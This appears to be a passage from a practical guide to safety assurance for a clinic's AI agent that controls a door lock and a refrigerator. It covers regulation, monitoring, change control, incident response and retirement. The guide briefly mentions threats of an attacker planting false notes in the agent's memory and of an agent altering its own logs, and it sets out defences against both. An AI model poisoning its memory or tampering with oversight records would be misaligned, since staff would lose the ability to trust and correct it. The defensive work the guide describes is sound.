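Three sets of official guidance cover most of what goes into such a case, but none binds the clinic. CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published principles for AI in OT in December 2025, and they state that following them is voluntary. The Australian-led guidance on agents followed on 30 April 2026, according to the NSA (2026), and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its edge AI guidance in July.

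| | CISA and partners | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Developers, vendors and operators of agents, mostly in IT | Security staff, with simpler steps for small organisations |
| Position on controlling equipment | Limit it unless a person is involved | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Use AI only where the value is clear, with a fallback that doesn't need it |
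| What this means for the clinic's door | A person must approve | The agent shouldn't control it | The door needs a way to work safely without the agent |

All three documents recommend access controls, human involvement in serious decisions, monitoring and an incident response plan, and the Australian-led guidance adds that organisations should test the plan. They also recommend asking whether AI is necessary. CISA tells operators to check first whether an established tool would be enough, and the Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

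The clearest difference is over what an agent may control. CISA describes industrial networks as layers, from sensors and actuators at the bottom to business systems at the top. Simpler predictive models typically work in the lower layers, and language models typically work in the business layers, on data sent up from the equipment. The clinic's agent doesn't fit this pattern because it uses a language model to send commands to the bottom layer.

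All three leave open how much evidence is enough, giving no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of tests. CISA admits that current international AI standards mostly suit IT systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that OT requires. It also leaves open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the results of existing evaluations can change with slight rewording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A clinic that followed every recommendation would still have no certificate, so it has to choose its own threshold and defend it in the case.

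### What the law requires

The law has more force, but it mostly binds product makers. In the EU, three laws matter most for equipment like the clinic's.

| EU law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines with powered moving parts, and their safety components | From 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software that can connect to a device or network | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, and the rest from 11 December 2027 |
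| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | AI in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists this as the corrected date, though older summaries give 14 January. A business takes on the maker's duties if it modifies a machine in a way the maker didn't foresee and the change adds enough risk to need new protective devices. A clinic that connects an agent to a motorised door should get legal advice before then on whether it would take on these duties.

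The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, the date set at adoption, makers must also design products securely and supply security updates. When the clinic buys a lock, it can therefore ask the maker how long updates will last.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, since the new dates don't depend on when technical standards appear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that AI which only assists users or improves performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. The agent's link to the refrigerator probably passes that test, because it only reads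 temperatures. Its link to the lock is less clear, because a wrongly opened door could endanger a nurse working alone.

Machinery follows a separate route. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Omnibus removed machines from the AI Act's direct technical obligations so that a maker doesn't need two assessments of the same safety component. Instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including risk management, technical documentation and reporting of serious incidents. The official consolidated machinery text of 29 May 2026 doesn't include this change because it predates the Omnibus.

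The Department for the Economy says that, until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published only one standard so far, on quality management for AI providers, and are still developing the others. A maker could not learn from that standard how to show that an AI-controlled door is safe.

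The clinic may already have some duties as a user of AI. It must take measures to help its staff understand the AI they work with, though White & Case notes that the Omnibus softened this duty.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of these three laws. It has rules for particular sectors, such as cybersecurity requirements for makers of connected medical devices, and some states have their own rules. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. The experts in Greig's report on the water attacks were still calling for mandatory federal OT rules in 2026.

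### Does the case become paperwork?

When no regulator asks for an assurance case, it can easily become a document that somebody writes once to justify a decision already made. This has happened where the stakes were much higher. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

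Such cases do fail in the way the objection describes, and there is little controlled evidence that writing one makes a system safer. A case that has never changed anything is probably just paperwork. But the clinic changed its design because somebody writing the refrigerator's case had to put down how quickly a nurse could arrive, and the lock's case stopped an installation.

The clinic can make this less likely by paying someone who didn't install the agent to spend an afternoon looking for reasons to doubt the case. The manager should sign the result by name. The case should fit on two pages, since nobody will reread 80. Most importantly, the clinic needs a way to tell when each assumption stops being true.

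### Turning assumptions into alerts

Suppose the clinic has fitted the keypad, and the lock's case now holds. The table lists what the clinic then monitors.

| Assumption | What the clinic records | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometers are right | The gap between them, battery levels and missing readings | A gap above 1.5 °C for 15 minutes, or no reading for 10 |
| The agent sends only what a visit needs | Commands for each approved visit | A fourth command |
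| The local software is what the clinic tested | A daily hash of each program, model and settings file | Any unplanned change |
| The cloud model behaves as it did in testing | Its version name, and its answers to 50 old emails a week | A new name or a wrong booking |
| The equipment is in contact | A signal every minute to a service outside the building | Ten minutes without a signal |
| The safeguards rarely have to act | Refrigerator cut-outs, blocked door commands and rejected signatures | Any cut-out, or five rejected commands |
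| People do their part | Morning temperature checks, and the time taken to approve visits | A missing check, or approvals that take under five seconds |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The clinic can't take a hash of a model in someone else's data centre, so it tests the model each week on the 50 old emails instead. If an update made the model mishandle 5% of emails, the test would have a 92% chance of catching at least one error. If the model mishandled 1%, the chance would be only 39%, so the test mainly catches large changes.

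The signal to an outside service addresses the power cut that invalidated the first case for the refrigerator. The service texts the nurse when the signals stop, so the alert doesn't need electricity in the clinic. She may still arrive too late to save the medicines, but she will know to check them.

Every time a safeguard acts, something before it has gone wrong. At about 312 commands a year and an assumed error rate of 1 in 10,000, the clinic should expect one unsafe command every 32 years. The probability of two in the same year would be about 1 in 2,000, so two would be strong evidence that the error rate is higher than the clinic assumed or that somebody is attacking. Engineers who arrive at 8:10 will also set off the timer, so the log has to separate those cases from the others.

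The agent must not be able to edit these records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and comparing agents' reports with independent ones. CISA adds that the logs should identify the AI separately from other machines and users. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that devices store signed logs during outages and send them once the connection returns.

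It also warns against sending too many alerts, and suggests acting on serious events immediately and reviewing the rest later. At the clinic, alerts about temperature, lost contact and the door could go straight to someone's phone. The manager could read the rest in ten minutes every Friday.

### Changes that reopen the approval

The approval covers the system that the clinic tested, so some changes cancel part of it.

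| Change | What it reopens | Work before reconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the cloud model | The heating and lock cases | The four-day simulation |
| New tool or add-on | Every case | A new graph of paths, the check for forbidden combinations and the simulation |
| New device or wider permission | The case for anything it can reach | All five test stages for that device |
| New software on the lock or heating controller | That device's case | Its fault tests on the bench |
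| New receptionist, evening appointments or a refrigerator in a warmer room | Any case that assumed otherwise | A new drill or measurement |

The change in the last row is the easiest to miss because it doesn't involve software. If the clinic starts evening appointments, a nurse may be alone in the building, and an intruder becomes a danger to her life as well as to property.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a new component needs only local checks if it keeps the same agreement with the parts around it, but that changing the agreement can invalidate several claims. For example, a replacement thermometer that reports in Celsius needs only a comparison with the other thermometer. If it reports in Fahrenheit, programs expecting Celsius will read 41 as dangerously hot when the medicines are at the correct 5 °C, so every program that uses the reading needs checking.

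Urgent security fixes are hard to fit into this process because waiting for tests leaves a known flaw open. The clinic should install the fix at once, but use the key and keep the device disconnected from the agent until the tests finish.

Large changes may also have legal effects. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems already in use before the AI Act's rules start to apply to them are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. A clinic with such a system should ask whether a major upgrade would bring it under the Act before going ahead.

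The clinic can also narrow its approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. The clinic should also set an expiry date for the approval, perhaps a year ahead, so that somebody rereads the case even if nothing seems to have changed.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose the lock's small computer reports five rejected commands at 10:15 on a Tuesday. The staff should work through five steps in order.

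1. **Put the equipment in its safe state.** The receptionist presses the switch that disconnects the agent's computer from the building. She then follows the instructions beside it and checks that the refrigerator shows about 5 °C. This comes first because equipment can do harm while people are still investigating.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** She removes the agent from the token issuer's list, then cancels its mailbox password, its key to the cloud model and the key it uses to sign commands. Existing tokens last up to ten more minutes, but the disconnected cable makes them useless from that computer.
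3. **Preserve the logs.** Nobody restarts or switches off the agent's computer, because that would erase whatever is in its working memory. Someone copies the records from the lock, broker, token issuer and router, along with the stored notes and recent emails, and asks the cloud provider to keep its own records.
4. **Run by hand.** Staff work as they do on the quarterly morning without the agent, for as long as the investigation takes.
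5. **Recover.** The installer finds out how the failure happened, reinstalls the software from signed copies and issues new credentials. The clinic repeats the six fault tests, reconnects one device at a time and corrects the assurance case.

If the alert comes at night, nobody is there to press the switch. The receptionist first revokes the credentials from home, and then somebody goes in to check the building.

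If an attacker planted a false note among the agent's stored notes in March, the clinic can bring the problem back by restoring them from last week's backup. The installer has to find out when the notes were last clean and restore a backup from that time, or delete them all. Deleting them would inconvenience the clinic very little.

The clinic should tell the lock's maker about a suspected flaw so that the maker can warn other customers. If patients' images may have leaked, EU data protection law generally gives the clinic 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. CISA recommends adding AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to an organisation's existing safety and incident plans. The clinic could add a page on these to its fire and emergency folder, and staff could practise the procedures on the same quarterly morning that they practise running without the agent.

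### Retiring the agent

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants a formal process for retiring a device that includes wiping it, verifying the wipe, documenting it and revoking the device's credentials. The clinic should close the accounts before it wipes the computer, because wiping doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied.

When the clinic retires the agent, it can work from the inventory it made at the start. It must remove the mailbox account, the cloud account, the agent's entry with the token issuer, the router's rules for the agent and any access the agent had to other firms' calendars. It must also delete the agent's signing key from the lock's small computer, which will otherwise keep accepting it. The clinic should ask the cloud provider to delete stored images and emails, and tell the cleaners if they still rely on the agent's door log.

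The clinic can wipe the disk by cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key and leaves the data unreadable. The clinic's computer unlocks its own disk when it starts, so the installer has to destroy the copy of the key inside the machine and any recovery copy elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends checking before purchase that a device supports cryptographic erasure, and physically destroying the storage in highly sensitive cases. The clinic also needs to erase its backups, but it should keep its incident logs and the assurance case for as long as a patient or insurer might ask about them.

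Before deleting the last copy of the old signing key, the installer uses it to send the lock a fresh "unlock" command at seven in the morning, with a receptionist's valid approval and code. If the door opens, the lock still accepts the agent's commands.
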